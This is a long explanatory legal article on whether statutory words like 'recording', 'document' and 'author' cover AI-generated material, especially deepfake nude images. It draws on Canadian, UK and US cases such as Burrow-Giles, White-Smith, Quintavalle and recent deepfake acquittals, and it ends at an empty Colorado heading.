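# How courts apply older statutory words such as "recording", "document", "signature", "witness" and "author" to AI-generated material

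## What does it mean for a legal word to presuppose a link to reality?

Many statutes set their scope with ordinary nouns such as "recording", "document", "signature", "witness" and "author". The legislators who chose those words could assume they knew how such things came to exist. A recording existed because a device had picked up light or sound from something that happened, and a signature existed because somebody had signed. Generative AI systems, which learn patterns from large collections of examples, can now produce images, sound and text that look or sound the same but were not made that way. When a court case involves such material, a judge has to decide whether the old word covers it.

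AI-generated material lacks the link to reality, meaning the causal connection between a thing (an image, a voice, a text, a mark) and the event or person the law assumes it came from. Occasionally a statute makes this link explicit. The UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines a photograph as "a recording of light or other radiation" on a medium that yields an image, so a picture produced without radiation falls outside the definition, however photographic it looks. More often the link is implicit in the everyday meaning of the word, and people had little reason to notice it while every recording was made by a recording device.

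### One person, three pictures

A photographer takes a picture of Anna, a well-known singer, as she crosses a street. Someone else runs that photograph through a "nudify" app, which replaces the clothes in a picture with an invented naked body. A third person types Anna's name and a description into an image generator, without uploading a photograph, and gets a realistic nude picture of her. Which of these three pictures is a "recording of" Anna?

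The camera photograph plainly has a link to reality, because light bounced off Anna, passed through a lens and left a pattern on a sensor. The nudified picture is harder to classify, because some of it (her face, perhaps, and the street) still comes from that light, while the body comes from software. How much survives depends on the edit. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for defences against nudification apps, covers attackers who replace only the body, the whole visible person, or the person and the surroundings. After an edit of the last kind, very little of what the camera caught may be left. The picture made from Anna's name does not come from a real scene.

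Those answers come from a causal test, a legal definition under which a court looks at how a thing came into being. An appearance test, under which the court looks at how the thing would look to a reasonable person, gives different results for the same pictures.

| Picture | Causal test | Appearance test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | Passes | Passes |
| Nudified photograph | Passes in part | Passes if the edit is convincing |
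| Picture generated from a name | Fails | Passes if it is realistic and recognisably Anna |

An image can also be a recording without looking like what it records. A genuine photograph taken in the dark, and so blurred that nobody could recognise a person in it, is still a recording of whoever stood there.

Canadian criminal law has used both tests. The *Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act* (2014) made it an offence to share an "intimate image" without consent. It defined such an image as a "visual recording of a person made by any means" in which the person is nude or sexually engaged and had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time of the recording. *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026), on the Canadian legal blog privacylawyer.ca, reads this definition as presupposing that the real person was at least present. On the same blog's reading, British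 Columbia's civil statute goes further by covering an image "whether or not the image has been altered in any way", so it includes a nudified photograph but not a picture generated from a person's name. Justice Canada's guide to the 2026 reforms, *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), similarly describes the earlier federal offence as not applying to sexual deepfakes (a deepfake is realistic generated or AI-altered material that seems to show a real person). Justice Canada's description does not bind judges, but Parliament acted on it.

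Since July 2026 the definition in Canada's *Criminal Code* has had two parts. The first keeps the recording and its privacy conditions. The second covers a visual representation made by electronic or mechanical means, including AI software, that shows an identifiable person and is "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". This second part is a test of appearance, and all three of Anna's pictures can now fall within one part or the other, provided the camera photograph is an intimate one. The US Take It Down Act, in the text on GovInfo, also tests appearance. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

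Some definitions test both how an image looks and how it was made. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, gave a working definition of a deepfake as a depiction that appears to be "an authentic recording of that person when it is not one". England's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which created an offence of making a "purported intimate image" of an adult, has a comparable structure. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and must not be one, or not only one. The words "not only" cover real photographs that have been nudified. Under such wording, the image's causal history still matters because a court has to be satisfied that the link to reality is absent or incomplete. That history can be hard to reconstruct. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind such images, nudify services say that they use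 generative AI but don't name the model, so outsiders cannot tell which model and training data were used to make a given picture.

### The four links

Britain's *Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862*, passed in the early years of photography, gave the author of a painting, drawing or photograph copyright for the author's "natural Life" and seven more years. Anyone who sold the work for the first time, or the negative of a photograph, lost the copyright unless the buyer had signed a written agreement reserving it to the seller. The words "photograph", "signed" and "author" each presuppose a different kind of past event.

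The words "recording" and "photograph" presuppose capture, in which a device registers an event as it happens. Legislators have relied on this link both to protect the recording as a kind of property and to protect the people it captures. Canada's voyeurism and intimate-image offences serve the second purpose. In *R v Jarvis* (2019), quoted by the law firm Toronto Defence Lawyers, the Supreme Court of Canada described the 2005 voyeurism offence as protecting privacy and sexual integrity, particularly against the abuse of new technology. The intimate-image offence followed several cases of cyberbullying and, as Criminal Law Notebook notes, was aimed at "revenge porn". In the standard case lawmakers had in mind, a private moment had really occurred and a former partner had a picture of it.

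The word "signature" presupposes adoption, a link between a mark and a person who accepts what the mark is attached to. Signing requirements give a court evidence of that acceptance, and they make people pause before they commit themselves. The full title of the English Statute of Frauds of 1677, which required signed writing for several kinds of contract, gave its purpose as the prevention of frauds and perjuries. Under the 1862 Act, the buyer's signature settled who owned the copyright, and it gave proof that the buyer had agreed to go without it. "Document" presupposes the same link when the law treats a paper as somebody's statement, as with a letter or an invoice. The link is looser where the word just means anything that holds information.

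The word "witness" presupposes that someone perceived an event. A witness saw or heard something, and is brought to court so that lawyers can test what they perceived, how well they remember it and whether they are honest. Witnesses to a will watch the signing so that they can vouch for it later. A chatbot can write a fluent account of a road accident, but questioning it would only produce more text, because it was not there and has no memory of the accident.

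Origination, the link behind "author" and "inventor", connects a work or an idea to the mind it came from. It identifies the person the law is meant to reward and often determines how long the reward lasts. The 1862 term, for example, ends seven years after the author's death, and a machine has no natural life from which to count. The 1988 Act states the link explicitly for databases, which are original only if the selection or arrangement of their contents is "the author's own intellectual creation".

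Because the purposes differ, the consequences of a missing link to reality differ too. A forged signature defeats the whole reason for requiring one. A fabricated nude picture defeats the use of photographs as evidence, but it still causes much of the injury that a real one would cause the person shown.

### Records and depictions

Sobel's *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026) states the capture link most clearly. Photographs and video recordings record events, in the sense that the events cause them, while deepfakes merely depict events. Sobel borrows terms from semiotics, the study of signs, and the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor explains them in his Jotwell review of a draft of the article. An "index" points to a real-world phenomenon, as a photograph does, while an "icon" resembles its subject without recording it, as a drawing does. On this account, even a realistic deepfake is closer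 to a drawing than to a photograph.

The distinction explains why a photograph can prove something. If Anna had worn a red coat that day, the photograph would show a red coat, whatever the photographer believed or wanted. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* summarises the philosopher Regina Rini's view that this independence from what anyone says lets video serve as a backstop for testimony, because people can check a witness's account against the footage and witnesses who know this speak more carefully. The picture generated from Anna's name would be the same whatever she had worn or done, so it can't confirm or contradict any claim about that day.

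An obvious reply is that people have faked photographs for a long time. The Cardiff article recalls the *New York Evening Graphic*, a newspaper that passed off composite pictures as genuine in the 1920s and 1930s. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) builds on the same history. It describes deepfakes as fake both in their content and in posing as the product of a camera. It argues that even undetectable ones are no worse a problem for courts than dishonest testimony or doctored photographs were a century ago, because lawyers can test any exhibit against its context. The paper may be too confident in juries. But its argument supports the causal account of evidence more than it hurts it, because lawyers who ask who took a picture and who has held the file since are examining its causal history, and a realistic look was never a substitute for that history.

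Privacy also depends on how an image was made. The 2014 Canadian definition requires a reasonable expectation of privacy "at the time of the recording", which can be assessed only if there was a recording and the person was in it. The part added in 2026 drops this condition, which privacylawyer.ca thought sensible because a made-up image has no time of recording. Made-up images can still do harm, and Sobel thinks pornographic deepfakes injure people whether or not anyone believes them. He concludes only that reasons for regulating records do not automatically justify regulating depictions, and he faults courts for treating invented depictions as factual records. Noti-Victor's one reservation was that Sobel's article could do more to show why it needs semiotics to reach that conclusion. The legal point holds without semiotics, because the 2014 wording already depends on when a recording took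 place.

### How an image generator makes a picture

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case decided in November 2025, the High Court in London described how the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion works. The process starts from an image of random noise. A trained network removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt, until the picture matches the prompt in meaning. The network learned to do this from a very large collection of images, and what it learned is held in numerical settings called weights. It does not consult the collection while making a picture, and the judge found that it does not store the collection either. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports trial evidence that one training set ran to about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller.

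Even so, some causal traces remain. The training images shaped every weight in the model, which occasionally reproduces part of one almost intact. Early versions of Stable Diffusion produced watermarks resembling Getty's, which the judge attributed to memorisation, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. The trace is stronger where someone has trained a small add-on file, known as a LoRA, on photographs of one person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where people request AI-generated images, describes these files as the main way of targeting particular people. The trace is strongest in a nudify app, where the face in the uploaded photograph may pass into the result unchanged. So light from Anna's real face may lie somewhere behind all three of her pictures, and a lawyer could argue that the generated one is,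 at several removes, a recording "of" her. But the surviving traces carry information only about what she looks like, and none about her being in the situation shown, because that never happened.

### Four approaches to an old word

Judges interpret statutes with gaps like this in different ways, and each approach can be applied to the 2014 Canadian phrase "visual recording of a person made by any means".

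Textualists give a statute's words the ordinary meaning they had when the legislature enacted them. A textualist would look at how people used "recording" in 2014, and would probably notice that "by any means" allows any method of recording but still requires a recording. The word can cover later devices, such as a camera invented in 2025.

Under purposive interpretation, a judge chooses, from the possible meanings of the words, the one that best serves the statute's aim. If the aim was to stop people from humiliating others with sexual images, the generated picture seems to fall within it, and the remaining question is whether "recording" can be read broadly enough to cover it. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) explains that the judge in *Getty* held that "article" in the 1988 Act could include intangible electronic items, because limiting it to physical objects would undermine enforcement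 where copying is electronic. She still refused to call the model an "infringing copy", since it did not store the works. Getty has taken its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Under the British always-speaking principle, courts normally apply a statute to circumstances as they are now, including technology that Parliament could not have foreseen. This removes the objection that nobody in 2014 was thinking of image generators, but it does not settle whether a generator's output belongs to the class of things that Parliament called recordings.

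Strict construction, which American lawyers call lenity, applies to criminal statutes. If real doubt about the meaning remains after a judge has used the ordinary tools of interpretation, the accused gets the benefit of it, on the reasoning that people deserve fair warning and that legislatures, not courts, should create crimes. A person charged under the 2014 wording over the picture made from Anna's name could rely on this rule, but someone she sued under a civil statute with the same definition generally could not. The same word may therefore cover more in a civil case than in a criminal one.

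## How have courts applied old words to earlier new technologies?

Courts applied old words to photographs, piano rolls, computer files and cloned embryos long before image generators existed. Often the new thing had a familiar origin but an unfamiliar form. A piano roll came from a composer's score, as printed sheet music did, but no pianist could read it. Generated output has a familiar form, but its origin is unfamiliar. The closest precedents are therefore an American case on whether a photograph has an author and the English litigation over cloned embryos, since both were disputes about origin.

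### A photograph as the "writing" of an "author"

In January 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company put 85,000 copies of it on sale. The copyright statute already expressly covered photographs, but the company argued that Congress had no power to include them. The Constitution lets Congress protect the "writings" of "authors", and the company said a camera mechanically transferred an object's appearance to a plate, leaving nothing for an author to do.

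In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court upheld Sarony's copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. Justice Miller reasoned that the Constitution's word "writings" covered more than text, because the Congress of 1790, which included many of the Constitution's framers, had protected maps and charts along with books. He thought Congress probably left photographs off its longer list of 1802 because photography had not yet been invented. He took an author to be the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted.

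Miller found support in *Nottage v Jackson*, an English decision from a year earlier under the Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862. The owners of a London studio had registered themselves as authors of a group photograph of the Australian cricket team. They lost because the author was the employee they had sent to take it. One judge described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture.

Both courts kept the requirement that an author be a person who had caused the picture, and each found such a person. Miller expressly left open the question of ordinary photographs, in which the operator may do little more than work the equipment.

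### A piano roll as a "copy"

By 1902 about 70,000 player pianos were in use in the United States, and manufacturers were making at least a million perforated paper rolls a year for them. The makers paid nothing for the tunes. A publisher that owned the copyright in two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", sued the company behind the Apollo player piano, relying on its exclusive right of "copying" the music.

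In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled against a music publisher, holding that piano rolls were not copies of the music they played. It defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the evidence was that even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so the Court regarded the rolls as parts of a machine. Other provisions supported this reading. A copyright owner had to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and put a notice on a visible part of every published copy, and an infringer forfeited every "sheet". The Court also doubted that Congress had meant to outlaw music boxes, which were well known when it passed the copyright acts.

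How the roll was produced did not affect this result. In one method, an arranger worked from the score and marked each perforation to match the order of the notes. The roll came directly from the composer's work, but it still did not count as a copy because of how it looked. Justice Holmes agreed with the outcome only because so many earlier decisions supported it. He wrote that on principle anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds ought to count as a copy, and that if the statute was too narrow for that, Congress should widen it.

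Congressional committees had put off a decision on mechanical reproduction until the Court ruled. Bills on the subject had been circulating since 1906, according to a study by Harry Henn, a Cornell law professor, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). At a hearing, the bandleader John Philip Sousa complained that manufacturers were using his work without paying for it.

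A year later Congress passed *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909), which gave composers control over settings of their music in "any form of record" from which it could be reproduced. Piano makers had warned of a monopoly because the Aeolian Company had signed exclusive long-term contracts with many publishers. The Act therefore provided that once an owner had let one manufacturer use a song, any other could use it for two cents a roll. Henn observes that the Act changed the result of the case but not its rationale. Congress gave composers a new right and did not redefine "copy".

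### An embryo without fertilisation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires a licence for creating or using human embryos outside the body. The Act defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", as ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* records. That described every embryo that clinics and laboratories were then producing. In cell nuclear replacement, the cloning method behind Dolly the sheep, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from another cell. If this works, the egg develops as an embryo does, without ever being fertilised.

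The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, argued in court that the 1990 Act either did not cover the technique or did not allow anyone to license it. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, Mr Justice Crane accepted that the Act did not cover it, because the Act required fertilisation and a cloned cell had not gone through it. His ruling left human cloning unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament had passed an emergency statute, the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation".

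The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002. It was willing to adopt a "strained" reading of a statute only if that reading was viable, without pushing the language to breaking point, and was plainly necessary to give effect to Parliament's intention.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed with the outcome in March 2003. According to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the judges read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when an embryo's protection began, not which embryos were protected. In their view, Parliament had described the embryos it knew about without meaning to exclude others. It was concerned with live human embryos outside the body, "not … the manner of their creation".

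Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, used a test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981). That case concerned a new, drug-induced method of abortion in which nurses did most of the work, although the Abortion Act 1967 required a doctor to terminate the pregnancy. The majority held that the method was lawful, and the test comes from Wilberforce's dissent, as Howells notes in *Quintavalle and the purposive approach* (2010).

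Under the test, a court presumes that Parliament directed its policy at the state of affairs it knew when it passed the Act. The court may apply the Act to new facts if they belong to the same genus as those Parliament had in view, or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. It should be less willing to do so when Parliament designed the Act to be restrictive, and much less willing when the new subject differs "in kind or dimension" from the original one. It may never fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done.

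Lord Bingham found that cloned and fertilised embryos were very similar organisms. A cloned embryo could grow into a genetic copy of the person who supplied the nucleus, but he thought this difference made regulation more necessary. In his view, Parliament could hardly have meant to control one group of live embryos strictly and leave the other unregulated.

Opponents thought the judges had done Parliament's work. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* complains of an "interpretative stratagem" that avoided a parliamentary vote, and recalls that the Warnock Report of 1984, the official inquiry behind the Act, had already discussed cloning. The complaint has some force, because a Parliament that knew about cloning may have chosen the word "fertilisation" deliberately. The Act even banned one form of nucleus replacement, on a cell taken from an existing embryo. But the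 challengers' reading implies that Parliament considered cloning, banned part of it and deliberately left the rest uncontrolled, which is hard to believe. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition, which now starts from "a live human embryo" and includes an egg undergoing any process capable of resulting in one.

Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* treats the ruling as a precedent for any case in which science has overtaken a statute. The Lords could disregard how an embryo was created because the Act's purpose did not depend on it. A court could likewise treat the camera's role in a "recording" as merely descriptive and apply the word to generated pictures. The analogy fails where the law relies on a recording as proof, because that purpose depends on how the recording was made. It is much stronger for a law meant to spare people sexual humiliation.

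### Computer data as a "copy of a photograph"

The English Court of Appeal faced a question close to the piano-roll one in a criminal case, *R v Fellows and Arnold* (1996). The Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibited taking and distributing indecent photographs of children, and "photograph" included a copy of one. The defendants had stored such images as data on a computer connected to the internet, where other users could access them. The court accepted that data on a disk were not a photograph, but found that they were "copies of photographs", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, and that giving other users access to them amounted to distributing or showing them. Nothing in the Act required a copy to be a visible picture itself.

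Nobody can read a disk or a piano roll by eye, yet the courts treated only the disk as a copy. The surrounding provisions explain much of the difference. The American copyright statute referred repeatedly to sheets, deposits and visible notices, while the 1978 Act dealt with the circulation of images, for which a file works at least as well as a print. The data on the disk also came from photographs of real children, so its link to reality was unbroken.

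The same reasoning could not apply to an image made entirely by software, because there would be no photograph for the data to copy. Parliament had already dealt with that possibility in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, though its changes came too late for Fellows and Arnold. As quoted in a judgment on Crimeline (2018), the amended Act counts as a photograph any stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph". It also has a separate category, the "pseudo-photograph", for an image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. Parliament adopted this appearance test more than thirty years before Canada added one for intimate images. Judges also interpreted the amended Act's verbs broadly. In *R v Bowden*, according to a law report in The Independent, the Court of Appeal held that a person who downloads or prints such data can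 be guilty of having "made" an indecent photograph.

### A digital edition as a "newspaper"

The UK charges value added tax on newspapers at a rate of zero. News Corp, publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun*, argued that its digital editions were also newspapers and sought a refund of more than £35 million for 2010 to 2016. It lost in the First-tier Tribunal, won in the Upper Tribunal on the always-speaking principle, and lost again in the Court of Appeal. All five Supreme Court judges rejected the claim in *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v News Corporation UK & Ireland Ltd* (2023).

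The UK Supreme Court's decision depended heavily on European law, which had let the UK keep the zero rates of VAT it had on 31 December 1975 but not add to them, and which required exemptions from the tax to be read strictly. Because of these limits, according to the court's press summary, judges should not apply the always-speaking principle "liberally". The court therefore looked at what defined a newspaper at the end of 1975, which was news printed on a physical object that the buyer could read in full without a device or anything else. A digital edition is a service that does need a device, and the court called the difference "one of kind, not merely degree".

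The date and purpose of the tax rules made an article on paper different in kind from the same article on a tablet, though a reader might not see it that way. HMRC, the tax authority, likewise attributes the result to the European constraints. Few statutes tie a court so firmly to one day in the past, so the case is weak authority for reading "document" or "recording" narrowly. *R&C Brief 6 (2023)* notes that a new zero rate has covered certain electronic publications since 1 May 2020.

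### Fixed meaning, new applications

In *Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham saw no conflict between the rule that words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them and the rule that a statute is always speaking. The meaning stays fixed, but the range of things that fit it can grow. He gave the example of an old Act about dogs, which a court could never apply to cats but could apply to animals that people regard as dogs now but did not when Parliament passed the Act.

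American textualists make the same distinction. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had to decide whether stock options were "money remuneration" under a 1937 tax on railway workers' pay. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, although new applications may arise as the world changes. "Money" meant a medium of exchange in 1937. Wages sent by electronic transfer fit that meaning today, even if employers seldom paid that way then. Shares do not fit it, because people do not ordinarily use them to pay for things.

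The rule can also make a statute broader than a modern reader expects. *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019) concerned a 1925 law that exempted certain transport workers' "contracts of employment" from compulsory arbitration. Many lawyers now use that phrase only for employees. The Court found that in 1925 it covered any agreement to do work, so the exemption applied to a lorry driver who was nominally an independent contractor.

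Canadian courts consider a statute's purpose from the start of interpretation. Under the "modern principle", a formula by the legal scholar Elmer Driedger that the Supreme Court of Canada endorsed in *Rizzo & Rizzo Shoes* (1998), judges read a statute's words in their entire context and ordinary sense, in harmony with the scheme and object of the Act and the intention of Parliament. In *Rizzo*, the Court had to decide whether a bankrupt employer had "terminated" its workers' employment, which would entitle them to termination pay. On a plain reading it had not, because bankruptcy is something that happens to an employer. The Court held that the workers were entitled to the pay because the Act was meant to protect people who lose their jobs. Ontario's Court of Appeal faced a similar choice in *R v Walsh*, where it had to decide whether a FaceTime call could involve a "recording".

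All three countries allow an old word to cover new things, but a judge must still decide how abstractly to state the old meaning. A piano roll is a "copy" of a tune if the word means anything from which the tune can be reproduced, but not if it means a readable score. The 2014 Canadian definition raises the same difficulty. A picture generated from Anna's name doesn't qualify if "recording" meant a lasting trace that an event leaves on a device. It would qualify if the word meant any lifelike image of a person, but hardly anyone would have explained "recording" that way in 2014.

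### Same kind, same mischief, too wide a gap

Judges in these cases often asked whether the new thing was the same kind of thing as the old. The answer depended on which feature they compared: the organism in *Quintavalle*, print and access in *News Corp*, and readability in *White-Smith*. They found the relevant feature by looking at what the statute was for and how its parts fitted together, so the comparison requires some view of purpose. The comparison alone does not settle whether appearance or causal history counts for Anna's generated picture.

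Courts also asked whether the new thing caused the same "mischief", meaning the harm the statute was meant to cure. This helped the prosecution in *Fellows*, because a shared file spreads an image as a print does. It did not help the publisher in *White-Smith*, where the Court conceded that the makers of the rolls might be using music without paying for it but said that was a matter for Congress. Anna can therefore show that the generated picture humiliates her much as a real one would and still lose, if a court concludes that the statute's words cannot be read to cover it.

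Courts could not always extend old words to new technology. In *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords refused to stretch the law of forgery to cover hackers who had used other people's passwords, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later. An extension is especially likely to be beyond a court's reach when it requires choices that the old words don't help with. The US Supreme Court could have called a piano roll a copy, but it could not have derived a two-cent royalty from that word. Extending Canada's intimate-image offence to generated pictures required similar choices, such as how realistic a picture must be and whether to keep the privacy condition. Canada's Parliament settled both in 2026, and a judge could not have derived either answer from the word "recording".

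## Is a generated nude image a recording or photograph of the person it shows?

Before Canada's Parliament replaced its old definition, two judges applied it to faked nude pictures, one in Ontario in October 2025 and the other in Nova Scotia in March 2026. Both acquitted the accused. The Colorado Supreme Court ordered a lower court to dismiss similar charges in October 2025, under a differently worded state law. An Amsterdam court had convicted a defendant in November 2023, although the Dutch statute did not mention deepfakes either.

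In each of these cases, someone had combined a real woman's or girl's face with a naked body that was not hers, but the statutes used different words. The Canadian offence covered a "visual recording", the Colorado definition listed photographs and other "reproduced" material, and the Dutch article used *afbeelding*, an everyday word for an image of any kind.

### A video call that nobody saved

Canada's 2014 definition, in section 162.1(2) of the *Criminal Code*, used the phrase "visual recording of a person made by any means". Two other details also mattered in court. The definition referred to a person exposing "his or her" genital organs or "her breasts", and it required a reasonable expectation of privacy both at the time of the recording and when the accused shared it.

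Judges first disagreed about "recording" in a case where the images were genuine. In September 2018, during a sexual assault trial in Toronto, Justice Kelly Byrne had to decide whether the offence of sharing intimate images without consent covered images sent over FaceTime that nobody stored. Law Times reported that she ruled it did not, because FaceTime streams live video and does not automatically preserve it. The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed in *R v Walsh* (2021 ONCA 43). According to the summary in the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R v MSK* (2026), the appeal judges found that Parliament had used intentionally broad language, and that nothing in the section suggested an image must be reproducible. They reasoned that limiting the word to outdated technology would defeat the offence's purpose, because people now use newer technology to exploit others sexually.

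The appeal judges accepted that a recording need not be permanent, but they had no reason to drop the idea that it captures something real. During a FaceTime call, a camera captures light from a person and a distant screen shows the image almost at once, so if the person turns away, the figure on the screen does too. The call is as closely linked to reality as a film is, but there is no stored copy.

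Prosecutors in Nova Scotia later relied on *Walsh* to argue that an image need not be "actually recorded" to count. The argument depends on an ambiguity, because "not recorded" can mean that nobody kept the image, as in *Walsh*, or that the scene never took place in front of a camera, as with a generated picture. *Walsh* supports the argument only in the first sense.

### A head on another body

The 2025 Ontario case has several names, including *R v NK* and *R v R.K.1*, so it is safest to search by its number, 2025 ONCJ 542. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit* (2025) reports that prosecutors charged a man over pictures of his wife that an unknown man received through Snapchat. Justice Brian Puddington considered two of them. One showed her in a bra, which was not enough nudity to meet the definition. In the other, somebody had placed her head on a naked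 body that was not hers.

Puddington rejected the second picture because the body and the breasts were not the woman's, according to the passage quoted by the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia. The judge thought Parliament would not have written "the person" and "his or her" if it had meant the section to cover fakes. Puddington also pointed to the lapsed Online Harms bill, whose separate definition covered convincing false images. The judge called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene", but found that it was not an offence under the section.

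This reasoning depends more on the word "her" than on "recording". If the naked body came from a photograph of another woman, every part of the picture was linked to a real person, but the parts came from two different people. The definition requires the same person to be both recorded and nude.

One reply to the argument from "her" is that the definition's phrase "in which the person is nude" can describe a picture without implying anything about real life. A painting can be one in which Napoleon sits on a white horse even if he never rode one. In the same way, a picture in which Anna is nude could be any picture that shows her nude, including the one somebody generated from her name. But the definition uses the word "recording", and a recording in which she is nude normally means that she was nude when somebody recorded her. The word "recording" therefore probably mattered more in the Ontario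 case than the judge's explanation suggests.

### Nudified photographs in Halifax

Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia heard a much fuller argument, on undisputed facts. The accused had gone to high school in Halifax with five women who knew of him but had not been his friends. He found their pictures on social media and used software, including the apps Undress and Clothoff.io, to make them appear naked. He sent some of the images to the women shown and others to other people. None of the women had agreed to any of this.

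He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, so the trial concerned only the remaining charge. No witnesses testified. Counsel agreed that the pictures met the nudity condition, which the Ontario picture had not met. The court still had to decide whether the pictures were visual recordings and whether the women had the required expectation of privacy.

Judge Duffy first applied the privacy condition to an invented scene by asking what the women could expect of the photographs they had posted. The judge drew on the factors that the Supreme Court of Canada had listed in *Jarvis*, the 2019 voyeurism case. The accused had secretly made the nude images from ordinary clothed photographs, and the subject matter of the nude images was as private as any could be. A person who posts a harmless picture on Facebook can reasonably expect that nobody will turn it into a nude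 one, even though software makes this easy. The judge found that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the accused made the images and when he sent them.

The finding mattered only if the pictures were recordings. But it shows that the privacy condition need not exclude generated pictures, provided a court treats the moment of generation as "the time of the recording". It also changes what the condition protects. The first factor on the *Jarvis* list is the place where the person was, and that factor had nothing to apply to in the Halifax case. In *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes*, an August 2026 article on the Canadian blog ABlawg, Emma Marck says she thinks the judge was really reasoning about consent and the use of the women's likenesses. She would drop the privacy condition for fakes, because it could lead courts to ask whether the victim had behaved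 immodestly.

The prosecution argued that the words "by any means" called for a broad reading of "recording", and that the pictures identified real people whose dignity the offence was meant to protect. The defence accepted that the definition went beyond photographs and films, but argued that generative AI, unlike FaceTime, was not a small step from earlier video technology. It added that software of this kind did not create images until 2017 and became widely known only in 2022, so Parliament could not have had it in mind.

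The prosecution's best evidence was a June 2013 report on cyberbullying and intimate images by a working group advising the federal, provincial and territorial justice ministers. The group wanted the offence to cover only real and identifiable people, which would leave out cartoons. It also warned that altered images "could provide an easy defence" if the definition was too restrictive, and advised that the offence should not require an unaltered image.

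The warning is good evidence that people behind the offence had thought about alteration, but it helps the prosecution less than it first appears to. The group feared the kind of easy defence a man might raise if he retouched a genuine nude photograph of a former partner and then said it was no longer a picture of her. In the Halifax case, nobody had taken a nude photograph in the first place. Parliament also did not mention alteration in the definition, whereas British Columbia later wrote "altered in any way" into its civil statute.

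The prosecution asked whether a photoshopped fingernail would take an image outside the law, if any change at all turns a real image into a fake. Judge Duffy regarded the difficulty of drawing that line as a reason to leave it to Parliament. The old definition did offer some help, though. It made a recording "intimate" because of the nudity or sexual activity in it, so a court could have asked whether a camera recorded the nudity or sexual activity. Retouching a fingernail leaves the record of the naked body intact, while a nudify app generates the naked body. This approach would still leave hard cases, such as a genuine nude photograph in which software has reshaped most of the body.

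Judge Duffy accepted that nothing in the definition expressly required a real image. But Parliament was by then considering a bill on sexual deepfakes, which the judge took as a sign that the existing law did not cover them. The defence had stressed that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had all legislated expressly on deepfakes. The accused was entitled to fair notice of what the criminal law prohibited. Fair notice matters even for someone whose conduct was plainly criminal under other sections, because the principle also governs which crime a person has committed, and this one carried up to five years in prison. The judge acquitted the accused, declining to "force-feed" AI into legislation that did not fit it.

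The ruling is narrow. It concerns a picture whose nude body is "entirely generated by AI using a real, identifiable face", and Judge Duffy never defined "recording". Marck takes the decision to mean that pictures "created by technology" are not recordings because no camera captured them. In the judgment, however, that contrast between generated and captured pictures appears in the account of the defence's case, and the judge then asks whether it matters. The judge based the conclusion on Parliament's role and on fair notice, so a civil court might read the word differently. Alberta's civil statute, as Marck notes, still covers only a "visual recording", and no reported decision has yet applied it.

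Parliament had used a broader noun in section 163.1 of the *Criminal Code*, the offence concerning sexual images of children, which covers any "photographic, film, video or other visual representation". Judge Duffy noted the difference between "representation" and "recording". The law professors Suzie Dunn and Robert Diab disagree about whether section 162.1 covered deepfakes, but agree that section 163.1 does. Courts in Quebec (*R c Larouche*, 2023) and British Columbia (*R v Legault*, 2024) have applied section 163.1 to deepfakes, though both were sentencing people who had pleaded guilty.

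The contrast is a strong argument for the acquittal, because Parliament could have used the wider word in 2014 and chose the narrower one. It is not conclusive, since Parliament may have avoided "representation" to leave out cartoons, as the working group had recommended, without deciding anything about fakes that look like photographs.

### "Digitally reproduced" in Colorado

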